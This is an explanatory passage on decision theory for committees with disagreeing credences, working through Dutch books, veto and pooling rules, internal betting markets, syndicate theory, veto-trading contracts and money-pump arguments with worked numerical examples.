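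Narrowing fails this test once it also covers changes over time. At ten o'clock, a bookmaker offers someone two tickets that each pay $1 if it rains, one for 50 cents and the other for 51 cents, and the person buys both on a whim. The slips blow away, so the bookmaker cancels the sales and offers the same tickets at five past ten. Someone who wavers might refuse both this time. But under the narrowing rule, buying the 51-cent ticket eliminated every credence below 51%, so it would be irrational to refuse the 50-cent ticket five minutes later.

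Planning and the sequence rule can pass. Their defenders can say that a rational agent needs to plan only for some series of decisions, or that the canceled tickets and the new offers don't form a sequence. Perhaps a sequence is a series that the agent expects to carry out, or sees as part of one larger action. Bets A and B would then form a sequence, and the two rounds of ticket offers would not. A committee's minutes would therefore have to record both what it decided and which decisions belong to the same agenda item.

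Mahtani doesn't claim that this resolves the Sally case. Elga's objection still applies to the sequence and planning rules, but Elga's own view has a problem too. If rational agents have sharp credences and these guarantee stable betting, then nearly everyone is irrational, because nearly everyone wavers about some bets. One could reply that people merely fall short of an ideal, but that wouldn't explain what is wrong with refusing both of Elga's bets. Mahtani argues that refusing both is stupid in the everyday sense, and that even ordinary people, who waver and so don't meet the ideal, would avoid it.

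The argument has less force against a formal committee. Under the veto rule, Low and High don't waver, since they reliably decline to buy or sell at any price between 10 and 80 cents. Mahtani allows for such cases, and describes an agent that always accepts a bet when its evidence and preferences don't settle the matter. The veto committee always refuses such bets, so it can predict its decision about Bet B, but its problem is that it predicts a refusal in both cases.

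### Picking between incomparable options

Bradley's *Pick the sugar* extends the discussion to preferences that are incomplete for reasons other than imprecise credences. It centers on a puzzle by the philosopher Brian Hedden. One box contains tickets for a safari and another contains tickets for a scuba diving holiday. Someone can't compare the two holidays, and adding $50 to either one wouldn't change that. On Monday they put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday they choose a box to keep.

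If they put the $50 with the safari and then take the scuba holiday, they miss out on $50 they could have had with the scuba holiday. But on Tuesday they choose between scuba and a safari with $50, and they prefer neither option to the other.

The mistake can be seen in a committee whose members all prefer more money to less. On Monday, they all reject the plan of putting $50 with the safari and then taking the scuba holiday. Suppose one member likes scuba so much that they prefer it without the $50 to a safari with it. This member wanted the money put with the scuba holiday. If the committee puts it with the safari instead, the member will vote on Tuesday for scuba without the money, since that is now the best option left. The committee is then no longer unanimous, although nobody's preferences have changed.

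Bradley blames the principle that an agent may choose any option as long as it doesn't prefer another one. An agent must choose an option it prefers to all the others, and it may not choose an option if it prefers some alternative. But Bradley holds that when an agent can't compare the remaining options, its preferences don't determine which of them it may take. It then has to pick one, as a shopper picks one of several identical cans of soup. How the shopper picks makes no difference, but Bradley thinks that some ways of picking between incomparable options are more rational than others, and that an agent should pick in a way that fits its earlier choices.

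Bradley calls this requirement a commitment and distinguishes it from a plan. People who assert something are committed to its logical consequences, including those they have never thought about. In the same way, someone who puts $50 in the safari box becomes committed to taking that box, without forming any intention. A committee following this approach needs a record of its past choices but not of its plans, so it can handle offers that nobody foresaw.

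A commitment works as a tie-breaking rule for Elga's bets. After the committee has refused Bet A, Low and High disagree about Bet B. Under the veto rule, the committee would refuse Bet B too. Under Bradley's approach, it checks the record of its earlier choices, sees that a second refusal would leave it worse off than taking both bets, and accepts Bet B. When Bet B is the only offer, the record is empty and the committee may accept or refuse.

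This still treats Sally's two cases differently, but Bradley limits the difference to picking, which is choosing when preferences don't settle the matter. Sally is picking in both cases, and Bradley accepts Separability for choices that preferences do settle. Bradley says she should honor a commitment on a particular Tuesday because she has to pick somehow, and a policy of honoring commitments keeps her from giving up free money. Similarly, someone may have no strong reason to exercise today, even though a policy of regular exercise is good for them.

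This answers the charge of plan-worship better than resolute choice can, because a commitment never overrides a preference of the agent as a whole. But it may not satisfy Low, who sees Bet B as an expected loss of $7.50, not as one of two options that are hard to compare. The committee accepts Bet B because High blocked Bet A. If the bookmaker had offered Bet B first, the record would have favored Bet A, which High values at −$5.

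Bradley leaves open how long commitments last. They might weaken with time, or end when someone reconsiders a serious conflict of values. If they last too long, a one-cent decision could settle the committee's large bets for years, as under the narrowing rule. If they lapse too soon, the bookmaker can wait them out and then offer Bet B.

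## Averaging the members' credences, and letting them bet with one another

A committee can also combine its members' credences into one credence instead of voting on individual bets. It then accepts every bet that has a positive expected value at that credence. The simplest method is a linear pool, a weighted average of the members' probabilities. With equal weights, Low and High have a pooled credence of 45% in H, the same as under the midpoint rule, so the committee accepts Bets A and B and refuses both reversed bets.

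Unlike the midpoint rule, a linear pool gives a probability function however many members there are, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against this committee by offering all his bets at once. But a bookmaker can make one by offering some bets before new evidence arrives and others afterwards.

### Acme Corp

Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, describe an imaginary company, Acme Corp, whose board is considering an anvil factory and a balloon factory. Half the directors, the anvil bloc, think the anvil factory has a 2/3 chance of success and the balloon factory a 1/3 chance. The other half, the balloon bloc, think the reverse. Both blocs regard the success of one factory as independent of the success of the other. The directors all want to maximize the company's expected profit and have equal say, so they agree to bet according to the equally weighted average of their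 credences.

Each factory would earn $10,000 if it succeeded and lose $11,000 if it failed. The members' average credence in success is 1/2 for each factory, so each has an expected loss of $500, and the board rejects both.

A stockbroker then offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one of the factories succeeds. The anvil bloc sees a 4/9 chance that only anvils succeed and a 1/9 chance that only balloons do, and the balloon bloc reverses these numbers. Both blocs therefore put the chance of winning at 5/9, so their average is also 5/9. The expected profit is about $556, and the board accepts.

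A year later anvils fail, but the outcome for balloons is still unknown. The broker offers a hedge that costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if balloons fail too. The anvil bloc thinks the chance of this is 2/3, and the balloon bloc thinks it is 1/3. The average is 1/2, which makes the expected profit $500, so the board accepts again. It has now paid $38,000 for bets that will return $37,000 whether balloons succeed or fail.

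If anvils had succeeded, the broker would have offered a hedge that paid if balloons succeeded, with the same result. The board's policy would have committed it to every bet even if she had announced her whole plan in advance. Under the veto rule, one of the two blocs would have vetoed the hedge.

### Averaging before or after the news

The board loses money because it lets each director update and then averages the results. A single agent who started with the board's average would update that average instead, and would reach a different answer. The blocs began with these credences:

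| | Both succeed | Only anvils | Only balloons | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil bloc | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Balloon bloc | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Average | 4/18 | 5/18 | 5/18 | 4/18 |

Once anvils have failed, only the last two columns are possible. Their values in the bottom row are in the ratio 5 to 4, so the updated average gives balloons a 4/9 chance of failing. At 4/9, the hedge is worth about $16,444, but the board paid $18,000 for it because it used a chance of 1/2.

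Neither bloc treats the success or failure of anvils as evidence about balloons. But the anvil bloc expected anvils to succeed, so the anvils' failure is evidence that the balloon bloc is the better judge, and the balloon bloc is optimistic about balloons. An agent who updates the average therefore becomes more confident in balloons, while a board that returns to equal weights after every event does not.

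Low and High have the same problem. Suppose again that both think the evening forecast is right 80% of the time. After a forecast of rain, their updated credences in H average 62.4%. But in the afternoon, their average credence is 47% that the forecast will be for rain, and 36% that it will be for rain and right. These averages imply a credence in H, given a forecast of rain, of 36/47, or 76.6%.

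A bookmaker can exploit the gap. In the afternoon he sells the committee a $1 ticket on H for 76 cents and promises a refund if the forecast is dry. If the forecast is for rain, he buys the ticket back for 63 cents, and the committee loses 13 cents. To profit after a dry forecast too, he also sells the committee a second ticket, which pays 6 cents if the forecast is for rain. He charges 2.8 cents for it, and the committee values it at 2.82 cents. Overall, the committee loses 9.8 cents after a forecast of rain and 2.8 cents after a dry one.

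### Limits on rules for combining credences

To avoid this trap, Russell and colleagues require that updating the members' credences and then combining them give the same result as combining them and then updating. A linear pool with fixed weights meets this requirement only if one member, the dictator, has all the weight. More generally, dictatorship is the only rule that meets it if the group's credence in each proposition depends only on the members' credences in that proposition.

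They also prove that no rule can meet the requirement while treating all members alike, treating all possibilities alike, and adopting any credence that every member shares. An example with two members shows why. Suppose tomorrow will be rainy, snowy or dry. One member gives these possibilities 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, and the other gives them 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. The group must give dry weather 2/7, because both members do. The two members' credences in rain and snow are swapped, so treating members and possibilities alike requires the group to give rain and snow 5/14 each.

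Now both members learn that it won't rain. One now gives snow 2/3 and dry weather 1/3, while the other does the reverse, so by the same symmetry the group must give each 1/2. But updating the group's earlier credences puts snow at 5/9. For groups of two, Russell and colleagues prove that the conflict arises even without the condition that the rule treat all possibilities alike.

These results apply to rules that calculate the group's credences from its members' current credences alone. A committee that remembers its past can instead average its members' priors once, at the start, and then update that average as a single agent would. Russell and colleagues list this among the rules that meet their requirement. When all the members learn the same evidence, this is the same as averaging their current credences with weights that shift toward whoever gave a higher probability to what happened.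 Acme's board would have been safe if it had given the anvil bloc less weight after the bloc was wrong about anvils.

### Geometric averaging

Geometric averaging avoids the trap without the committee having to remember anything. For each complete possibility, the committee multiplies its *n* members' credences, takes the *n*th root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Low's credence of 0.1 in H and High's credence of 0.8 give √(0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.283. Their credences in the opposite of H give √(0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.424. Rescaling gives the committee a credence of 40% in H. The order of averaging and updating makes no difference, because learning that something didn't happen removes some possibilities and leaves the ratios among the rest unchanged.

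At Acme, the geometric average of the two blocs' credences is 1/4 for each of the four combinations. The broker's bet on the pair then has a 1/2 chance of winning and an expected loss of $1,500, so the board refuses it and avoids the Dutch book. But every director expected that bet to earn $556. Whenever a group's probability function is not a weighted average of its members' functions, there is a bet that every member endorses and the group refuses. *A Dutch Book argument for linear pooling* (2018), a post on a philosophy blog, uses betting to argue for the linear pool.

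The choice between the two averages therefore depends on whether a group should respect unanimous opinions about a bet or respond to evidence as a single agent would. Russell and colleagues show that a rule must be a weighted geometric average if it meets their updating requirement, treats possibilities alike and is continuous. Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* extends the result to groups whose members also differ in what they value. Under mild conditions, such a group is rational both at one time and over time only if it combines values linearly and beliefs geometrically. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* (2025) surveys both averages, along with proposals that pool opinions into an imprecise credence.

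In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) object that both averages ignore how much evidence each member has. In their example, Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and Beatrice has seen 3 heads in 10. Each gives the next toss a 30% chance of heads, so both averages are also 30%. But the group's 30% could rest on 10, 100 or 110 tosses, and how quickly the group should change its mind depends on which. If Ahmed and Beatrice watched some of the same tosses, the group also has to avoid counting those twice. Pooling whole priors about long series of tosses would capture how quickly each member would change their mind, but not how much their evidence overlaps.

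### Betting from separate accounts

A committee that shifts its weights can keep track of them with a market among its members. Suppose the committee splits a $100 fund into a $50 account for each member, and each member now wants its own account to grow. Low and High can then bet with each other, which moves money between their accounts but leaves the committee's total unchanged. High will buy a $1 ticket on H from Low at any price between 10 and 80 cents, and both will expect to profit.

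How many tickets the members trade, and at what price, depends on their attitudes to risk. Suppose each has logarithmic utility, so that doubling an account is equally valuable whatever its size. Each member then bets according to the Kelly criterion, which gives the fastest long-run growth of wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies markets in which everyone bets this way.

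Take a member with *w* dollars and credence *p*, who can trade tickets at price *m*. After buying *q* tickets, the member will have *w* + (1 − *m*)*q* if H is true and *w* − *mq* if it is false. (A negative *q* means selling.) The member chooses *q* to maximize

*p* ln(*w* + (1 − *m*)*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln(*w* − *mq*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*q* = *w*(*p* − *m*) / (*m*(1 − *m*)).

The member buys if its credence is above the price and sells if it is below, in proportion to the money in its account. Purchases have to match sales, so the members' values of *q* must add up to zero. They all have the same denominator, so the values of *w*(*p* − *m*) must add up to zero as well, which means that

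*m* = Σ*wᵢpᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*.

The price is therefore the average of the members' credences, weighted by their wealth. For Low and High, who are equally rich, it is 45 cents, and High buys about 70.7 tickets from Low for $31.82.

Putting *q* back into the expressions for the member's money shows that each account changes from *w* to *wp*/*m* if H is true, and to *w*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*) if it is false:

| Member | Before | If H is true | If H is false |
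|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $50.00 | $11.11 | $81.82 |
| High | $50.00 | $88.89 | $18.18 |

Low ends up with 1/9 of the money if it rains and 9/11 if it doesn't, and High has the other 8/9 or 2/11. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers if we treat each member's share of the money as the probability that this member's credences are the right ones. To update on H, the rule multiplies that probability by the member's credence in H and divides by the average credence in H. If it rains, High's share becomes 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.45, or 8/9.

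The new shares affect the next price even though neither member has changed an opinion. Suppose Low and High also give rain the day after tomorrow 10% and 80%, whatever happens tomorrow. A ticket on the later day's rain will cost about 72 cents if tomorrow is rainy and about 23 cents if tomorrow is dry.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such bettors, each with a fixed credence chosen at random, who bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of one half. The price closely followed the proportion of times the event had happened so far. In one run, after the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the richest bettors had credences near 2/3.

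They also prove a limit on how much less accurate the price can be than the best member's forecasts. They score each forecast by ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. Over any series of events, the price's total score exceeds the best member's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that member's starting share of the money. For Low and High this is ln 2, about 0.69, however long the series lasts. The guarantee covers only the price's accuracy, not whether the committee earns anything from internal bets.

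### Acme's bets with changing weights

Suppose Acme's two blocs have equal accounts and logarithmic utility and bet with each other on the factories. The board keeps the company's money in a separate fund and uses the internal price as its credence when deciding on outside bets.

Tickets on anvils succeeding cost 50 cents. Both blocs put the chance that exactly one factory succeeds at 5/9, so any weighted average of their credences is also 5/9. The board therefore accepts the broker's bet on the pair.

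When anvils fail, the anvil bloc's share of the internal money falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because it had given that outcome a probability of 1/3 while the price implied 1/2. The balloon bloc's share rises to 2/3. The board's credence that balloons will fail is now 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/9. The hedge is worth about $16,444 and costs $18,000, so the board declines it. If anvils succeed instead, the shares shift the other way, and the board declines the opposite hedge for the same reason. The broker's plan fails because the board holds only the bet on the pair, which could still win.

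The same reasoning protects the board from every other series of offers that relies on news about the factories. Its shifting weights make its credences equal to those of one agent who began with the average prior and updated it. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from such an agent, by the same argument that protects a veto committee when bets follow new evidence. The board doesn't need a market to shift the weights, because a secretary could adjust them by Bayes' rule.

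### Other attitudes to risk

The linear average comes from logarithmic utility. Suppose instead that the members have constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that they would accept the same bets however rich they were. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, give such a member the utility function −e^(−*cy*) for *y* dollars, where a larger *c* means more aversion to risk. The member then buys

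*q* = (1/*c*) ln[ (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × ((1 − *m*) / *m*) ]

tickets. If every member has the same *c*, purchases match sales when the odds implied by the price are the geometric mean of the members' odds. Low's odds on H are 1 to 9 and High's are 4 to 1, so their geometric mean is 2 to 3 and the price is 40 cents.

Members with different risk tolerances (here 1/*c*) get different weights. If High had twice Low's tolerance, the price would rise to about 55 cents. Pennock and Wellman see this as an answer to an old complaint about pooling, that nobody can say what it means to call one expert twice as good as another. The weights now measure how much risk each member will bear, though a member who will bear more risk isn't necessarily more reliable.

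This committee also acts as a single agent toward outsiders. Suppose each member has a risk tolerance of $20 and an outsider offers to trade tickets at 30 cents. High wants to buy about 44.7 tickets and Low wants to sell about 27.0, so the committee buys a net 17.7. A single agent with a credence of 40% and a risk tolerance of $40 would buy the same number. The committee buys below 40 cents and sells above it, so nobody can profit by selling it tickets and buying them back.

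But the committee doesn't give more weight to members whose bets pay off. Members with constant absolute risk aversion place the same bets however much money they have, so if it rains tomorrow, High gets richer but has no more influence on the price. If both members keep the same opinions about the following day, the price stays at 40 cents.

The same attitude to risk explains how a market can price a ticket below every member's credence that it will pay. In *Machine Learning Markets*, Storkey (2011) extends the geometric result to any number of outcomes, with the aim of using markets to combine machine learning models. If Acme's blocs trade tickets on all four combinations, each ticket costs 25 cents. A pair of tickets that pays $1 if exactly one factory succeeds therefore costs 50 cents, although both blocs give that event a probability of 5/9.

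The bets the blocs already hold keep them from buying more. The anvil bloc has bet on anvils succeeding alone and against balloons succeeding alone. It will be rich in the case it thinks more likely and poor in the other, so an extra dollar would probably arrive when the bloc needs it least. The broker was asking $20,000 for a bet that pays $37,000, or 54 cents per dollar of payout. After trading with each other, neither bloc wants the bet at that price, so following the geometric average no longer means overruling either of them.

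Risk-neutral members who can't go into debt stake everything they have. High puts $50 on H and Low puts $50 against it, so the price is 50 cents. After one day, the winner has the whole $100, and the committee acts on the winner's credence from then on. Bayes' rule would have left the loser with a share of 1/9 or 2/11.

In 1959, Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale studied a market of this kind that worked like pooled betting at a racetrack, where the winners divide all the money staked. They described some of its results as pathological. For instance, if two equally rich members had credences of 60% and 90%, the price would be 60 cents, and the more confident member would have no influence on it. Pennock and Wellman attribute these results to the fixed budgets, and use risk aversion to limit bets instead.

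In *Who should we believe?*, Gollier (2003) assumes that a group shares its risks efficiently and asks what probabilities it should then use. The linear average is right only if every member has logarithmic utility, and the geometric average requires constant absolute risk aversion. With other attitudes to risk, the group's probability can depend on how much the members disagree as well as on their average credence. Suppose Mr. Jones gives a flood a probability of 10% and an earthquake 5%, while Mrs. Jones gives them 20% and 25%. If the couple's relative risk aversion is constant and higher than under logarithmic utility, which Gollier considers plausible, they should treat the earthquake as less likely than the flood, although their average credence in each is 15%.

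### Wilson's conditions

The economist Robert Wilson studied when a group that shares risk, which he called a syndicate, can act as one agent. In *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967), he found a special case in which a group behaves like an individual whose probabilities and attitude to risk combine those of its members. In 1968, he stated general conditions under which a syndicate can act as one agent.

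According to Gollier, Wilson showed that the group's probabilities are independent of its wealth only if each member's risk tolerance is linear in wealth, with the same slope for everyone. Risk tolerance is −*u*′/*u*″, where *u* is the member's utility function. For logarithmic utility it equals the member's wealth, so the slope is one, and for constant absolute risk aversion it doesn't change with wealth, so the slope is zero. Members who all have logarithmic utility therefore meet the condition, and so do members who all have constant absolute risk aversion, even if some are more cautious than others.

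A mixture of the two types doesn't meet it. Suppose Low has constant absolute risk aversion with a tolerance of $50, and High has logarithmic utility. The price of a ticket on H is about 39 cents if High has $50 and about 74 cents if High has $500. Neither member's credence changes, but the committee seems much more confident of rain when it is richer. An outsider couldn't explain its choices at every level of wealth with one credence and one utility function.

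Wilson also stated the conditions in terms of how the members divide the group's money. He claimed that when their beliefs differ, the group acts as one agent if and only if, in each state of the world, every member's share is a linear function of the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) showed in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* that the "only if" part is wrong.

In a counterexample by Amershi and Stoeckenius, two members have logarithmic utility and different beliefs, so together they act as one agent whose belief is an average of theirs. A third member has a different attitude to risk but holds that average belief. The three act as one agent, although they don't divide the money linearly. This works only because the third member's belief happens to match the average, and the third member could not form such a group with just one of the others. A group must still share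 linearly if it is to act as one agent whatever its members believe.

### A shared price without a shared belief

After Low and High have traded, each is willing to buy or sell another ticket at about 45 cents, even though Low still thinks H has a probability of 10% and High still thinks it is 80%.

They agree on the price because their bets have changed how much they need money in each kind of weather. Under logarithmic utility, the value of an extra dollar is 1 divided by the money a member already has. Weighted by probability, an extra dollar is worth 0.1/11.11 to Low in the rain and 0.9/81.82 in dry weather. For High, these values are 0.8/88.89 and 0.2/18.18. Both pairs equal 0.009 and 0.011, a ratio of 45 to 55. High thinks rain is more likely than Low does, but High will also have more money if it rains and so will need an extra dollar less.

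As with the farmer and the hotel owner, a shared price is enough to stop a bookmaker from profiting by buying from one member and selling to the other.

Pennock and Wellman assume that members don't change their credences when they see a price. This would be a strange assumption if Low and High disagreed only because they had seen different evidence. Low could then infer something about High's evidence from High's eagerness to buy, and the price would reflect the evidence of both. Economists have proved "no-trade" theorems about such cases, in which fully rational traders replace their own estimates with the market's and have no reason left to bet. Internal bets are therefore easiest to explain when members start from different priors, because each can then know what the other thinks and still disagree.

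Members can also give the price some weight without adopting it as their credence. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that someone who bets a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount acts like a full Kelly bettor whose credence lies between their original one and the price. If Low and High each bet half the Kelly amount, the price is still 45 cents, but they act as if their credences were 27.5% and 62.5%. If it rains, High ends up with about 69% of the money instead of 89%.

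### Members who share a purse

Every internal bet requires at least two accounts. Low and High care only about the committee's total, so neither gains anything from a bet between them. The fund has $100 before the bet and $100 afterwards, whatever the weather, and neither member would pay even a small fee to arrange it. The market results therefore don't apply to Low and High until something gives them separate interests.

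The members of a real committee might have such interests. A trading firm, for example, could pay each desk according to its own profits. Members who share their money might also bet for influence. Suppose their account balances are only voting weights, which determine whose credence the committee will act on next week. High, who thinks rain is likely, would give up some influence after a dry day in exchange for more after a rainy one, and Low would accept. Each expects the trade to lead to better decisions about the shared money, because each trusts its own judgment. Members could instead sign contracts about their vetoes, which would require no internal bets.

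But the weights will follow Bayes' rule only if each member's utility is logarithmic in its influence, and members who share a purse need not value influence that way. If they valued each extra percentage point as much as the last, they would stake all their influence, and bets on a single day's weather would put one member in charge.

Members who care about influence may also misreport their credences. Pennock and Wellman see an advantage in markets because people have to back their opinions with money, whereas ordinary pooling assumes that they are honest. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) analyzes members who report strategically to an equally weighted average. It finds that their reports reach the same equilibrium as the bets in a racetrack market whose bettors are equally rich and risk-neutral. If Low wants the committee's credence to be as close as possible to 10% and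 High wants it as close as possible to 80%, Low will report 0% and High will report 100%. The committee will then act on 50%, although averaging their honest credences would give 45%.

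## The argument that veto-holding members will sign contracts

If High gave up its veto over Bet A and Low gave up its veto over Bet B, they could collect the certain $5 from the two bets without betting against each other. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that members of any committee under the veto rule have reason to trade vetoes like this, and that they will keep trading until the committee acts like a single agent. They credit the idea to Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who talked Wentworth out of the opposite view.

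### Preferences that a committee can reproduce

In an earlier essay, *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth asked whether every system that avoids wasting resources must maximize a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes the system prefers. Suppose someone won't swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni pizza, or the reverse. Their choice depends on which pizza they already have. Yet nobody can exploit them, because they never pay for a series of trades that leaves them with the pizza they started with.

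This person has incomplete preferences. Wentworth argued that a committee under the veto rule can reproduce any such preferences over a finite number of options, as long as they contain no cycles. One way to build the committee is to list the options from best to worst in every order that fits the agent's preferences, and give each list to a different member. If the agent prefers one option to another, every list ranks it higher. If the agent doesn't rank two options, some lists put the first higher and others the second, so at least one member vetoes a swap in either direction. A much smaller committee is often enough.

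Markets were Wentworth's main example. If Alice likes peppers, Bob likes mushrooms, and Alice owns nearly everything, a market of the two will sell mushrooms for peppers at prices it would refuse if Bob were the rich one. Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* reconstructs his conversation with Wentworth about such cases. In it, Wentworth describes two offers to the market. The first would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. The second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so the market passes up a net gain of two peppers.

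Soares agrees that nobody can drain such a market of its goods, but argues that competent traders would take the gain. Alice and Bob would accept both offers, Alice would give Bob a pepper, and each would end up with one more pepper than before.

### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell develop this reply with two friends, David and John, who share a pizza. People sometimes offer to exchange it for a pizza with another topping, and the friends accept only if both prefer the new one. They value the toppings as follows:

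| Friend | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. No utility function can represent these choices by giving unranked toppings the same number, because mushroom and pepperoni would each have the same number as anchovy, and therefore the same number as each other.

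Before any offers arrive, the friends can sign a contract. John gives up his veto over swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David gives up his veto over swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they now rank every topping, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Whether both benefit depends on the offers they expect. Suppose they expect one offer an evening for 80 evenings. On 20 evenings they will have mushroom and someone will offer anchovy, and on the other 60 they will have anchovy and someone will offer pepperoni. The contract would give David 20 swaps he likes and 60 he dislikes. His total utility would fall from 200 to 180, so he wouldn't sign.

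Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomize the contract. John gives up his veto for certain, while David gives up his only with probability 1/3, decided by a single random draw when they sign. On average, the friends gain 20 anchovy pizzas and lose 20, so the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same. Overall, the contract replaces an average of 20 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both prefer. David's expected total rises from 200 to 220, and John's from 100 to 120.

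### Why the contracts would continue

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences "strongly incomplete" if an agent prefers one option to another but doesn't rank some third option against either of them. For David and John, the third option is anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such members can always find a randomized contract that moves probability from the worse option to the better one and leaves the probability of the third unchanged. Giving up one veto makes the third option more likely and giving up the other makes it less likely, so the members can set the probability of giving up each veto so that the two effects cancel.

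If preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function can represent them. Suppose a committee prefers X to Y and doesn't rank Y against Z. It must rank X against Z, because otherwise Z would be unranked against both X and Y. It can't prefer Z to X, because it would then also prefer Z to Y. So it prefers X to Z, just as it would if Y and Z were equally good. By the same reasoning, any option that it doesn't rank against X is better than Y. The committee can therefore sort the options into groups of equals and number the groups from worst to best.

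Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only a utility maximizer is stable, because members with strongly incomplete preferences can always sign another contract that benefits them all. They give only the core of the argument and leave a rigorous version to others. Economists would call the result a representative agent, a single agent whose choices match those of the whole market. Most economists doubt that real markets have one. Wentworth and Lorell say that if these economists are right, someone could earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts.

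A committee can have a utility function and still lack a shared prior. For example, the maximin rule ranks every position a committee could hold, but no single credence explains the choices it leads to in Ellsberg's problem.

### Bets A and B as pizzas

Low and High are in the same situation as David and John. When the bookmaker offers Bet A and then Bet B, three positions matter, with values in dollars:

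| Committee holds | Low | High | Matching pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bets | 0 | 0 | Mushroom |
| Bet A | +12.50 | −5 | Anchovy |
| Bets A and B | +5 | +5 | Pepperoni |

Low ranks the positions as David ranks the pizzas, and High ranks them as John does. The committee prefers both bets to no bets but doesn't rank Bet A alone against either option, so its preferences are strongly incomplete. A contract to take both bets is worth $5 to each member. The members don't need to randomize the contract, because both bets are certain to be offered. They also don't need to pay each other, because the winnings go into a shared fund.

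Randomizing helps if Bet B is less certain to be offered. Suppose the bookmaker will offer Bet A and then, with probability 40%, Bet B. A contract to take every bet he offers is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 12.50, or $9.50, to Low. It is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5, or −$1, to High, so High won't sign. A contract to refuse Bet A but take Bet B if it comes is worth −$3 to Low and $4 to High, so Low won't sign. But if a coin toss decides between the two contracts, the arrangement is worth $3.25 to Low and $1.50 to High, and both will sign.

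Contracts can help even when no sure gain is available. Suppose the bookmaker will offer only one bet and tosses a fair coin to decide which. The committee would veto either one. Agreeing beforehand to take whichever bet comes has an expected value of $2.50 for both Low (½ × 12.50 − ½ × 7.50) and High (½ × 10 − ½ × 5). Soares gives an example in which a market will receive, with equal probability, either an offer that earns Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, or the same offer with Alice and Bob swapped. Even if they can't pay each other, they should agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes.

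The contract argument covers more cases than Elga's, which concerns only sure gains. A committee that refuses a single bet might have avoided a $10 loss, but its members would still have preferred to sign the contract beforehand.

### A money pump for completeness

Philosophers have also argued directly that incomplete preferences are irrational. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) makes this argument with money pumps, in which an agent knows all the offers in advance and still pays for something it could have kept for free.

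Gustafsson distinguishes being unable to compare two options from being indifferent between them. If someone is indifferent between an apple and an orange, charging a cent for the orange makes them prefer the apple, but if they can't compare the two, a cent may make no difference. The committee can't compare Bet A with having no bets, because adding $5 to having no bets still doesn't settle which is better.

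An agent that picks freely between options it can't compare might lose money on these bets. If it starts with both, it might give up Bet B, since it can't compare a guaranteed $5 with Bet A alone. It might then give up Bet A, since it can't compare Bet A with nothing, losing the $5. But it might also refuse the first step or stop after it, so a bookmaker couldn't count on the profit. Gustafsson thinks an agent that looks ahead should avoid the first step, and therefore builds a money pump that forces the loss.

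Suppose someone has an apple and can't compare it with an orange, even if one of them costs a cent or two. A trader makes up to four offers, and the trading ends as soon as the person accepts one:

1. Keep the apple and pay 1 cent.
2. Keep the apple and pay 2 cents.
3. Swap the apple for an orange.
4. Swap the apple for an orange and pay 1 cent.

Anyone who refuses all four offers keeps the apple for free. But at the fourth offer, the person might choose either way. Refusing the third offer could therefore lead to paying a cent for the orange, and it couldn't lead to anything they prefer to a free orange. Gustafsson argues that they should accept the third offer as a precaution. At the second offer, they are then effectively choosing between an apple for 2 cents and a free orange, and again they might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore lead to paying 2 cents for the apple,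 and it couldn't lead to anything they prefer to the apple for 1 cent. So they accept the first offer and pay a cent for their own apple.

A committee under the veto rule would refuse all four offers. If one member prefers the apple and the other prefers the orange, the first vetoes both swaps. Both members can predict this, so they have no reason to pay for protection against their own later choices.

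Gustafsson considers a similar defense, in which an agent plans to keep the apple and follows the plan unless it prefers to do something else. He accepts that this would block his argument if rationality required it. But he doesn't think it is irrational to abandon the plan at the fourth offer, because the agent doesn't prefer keeping the apple to buying an orange for a cent, and the free orange that made paying look foolish is no longer available. This reply works better against an undecided person than against a committee whose rules already settle what happens when its members disagree.

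Gustafsson also doesn't count passing up a sure gain as exploitation, since even sensible agents must sometimes do it. Suppose a trader endlessly offers someone more money, but takes everything back and charges a fee if they never stop accepting. Wherever they stop, they could have gained more by stopping later. Low and High don't have this excuse, because they can take both bets and no other plan is better for both of them. Still, by Gustafsson's standard nobody has pumped money out of the committee, so the case for completing its preferences rests on what its members would gain by signing a contract.

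### Making and keeping an agreement

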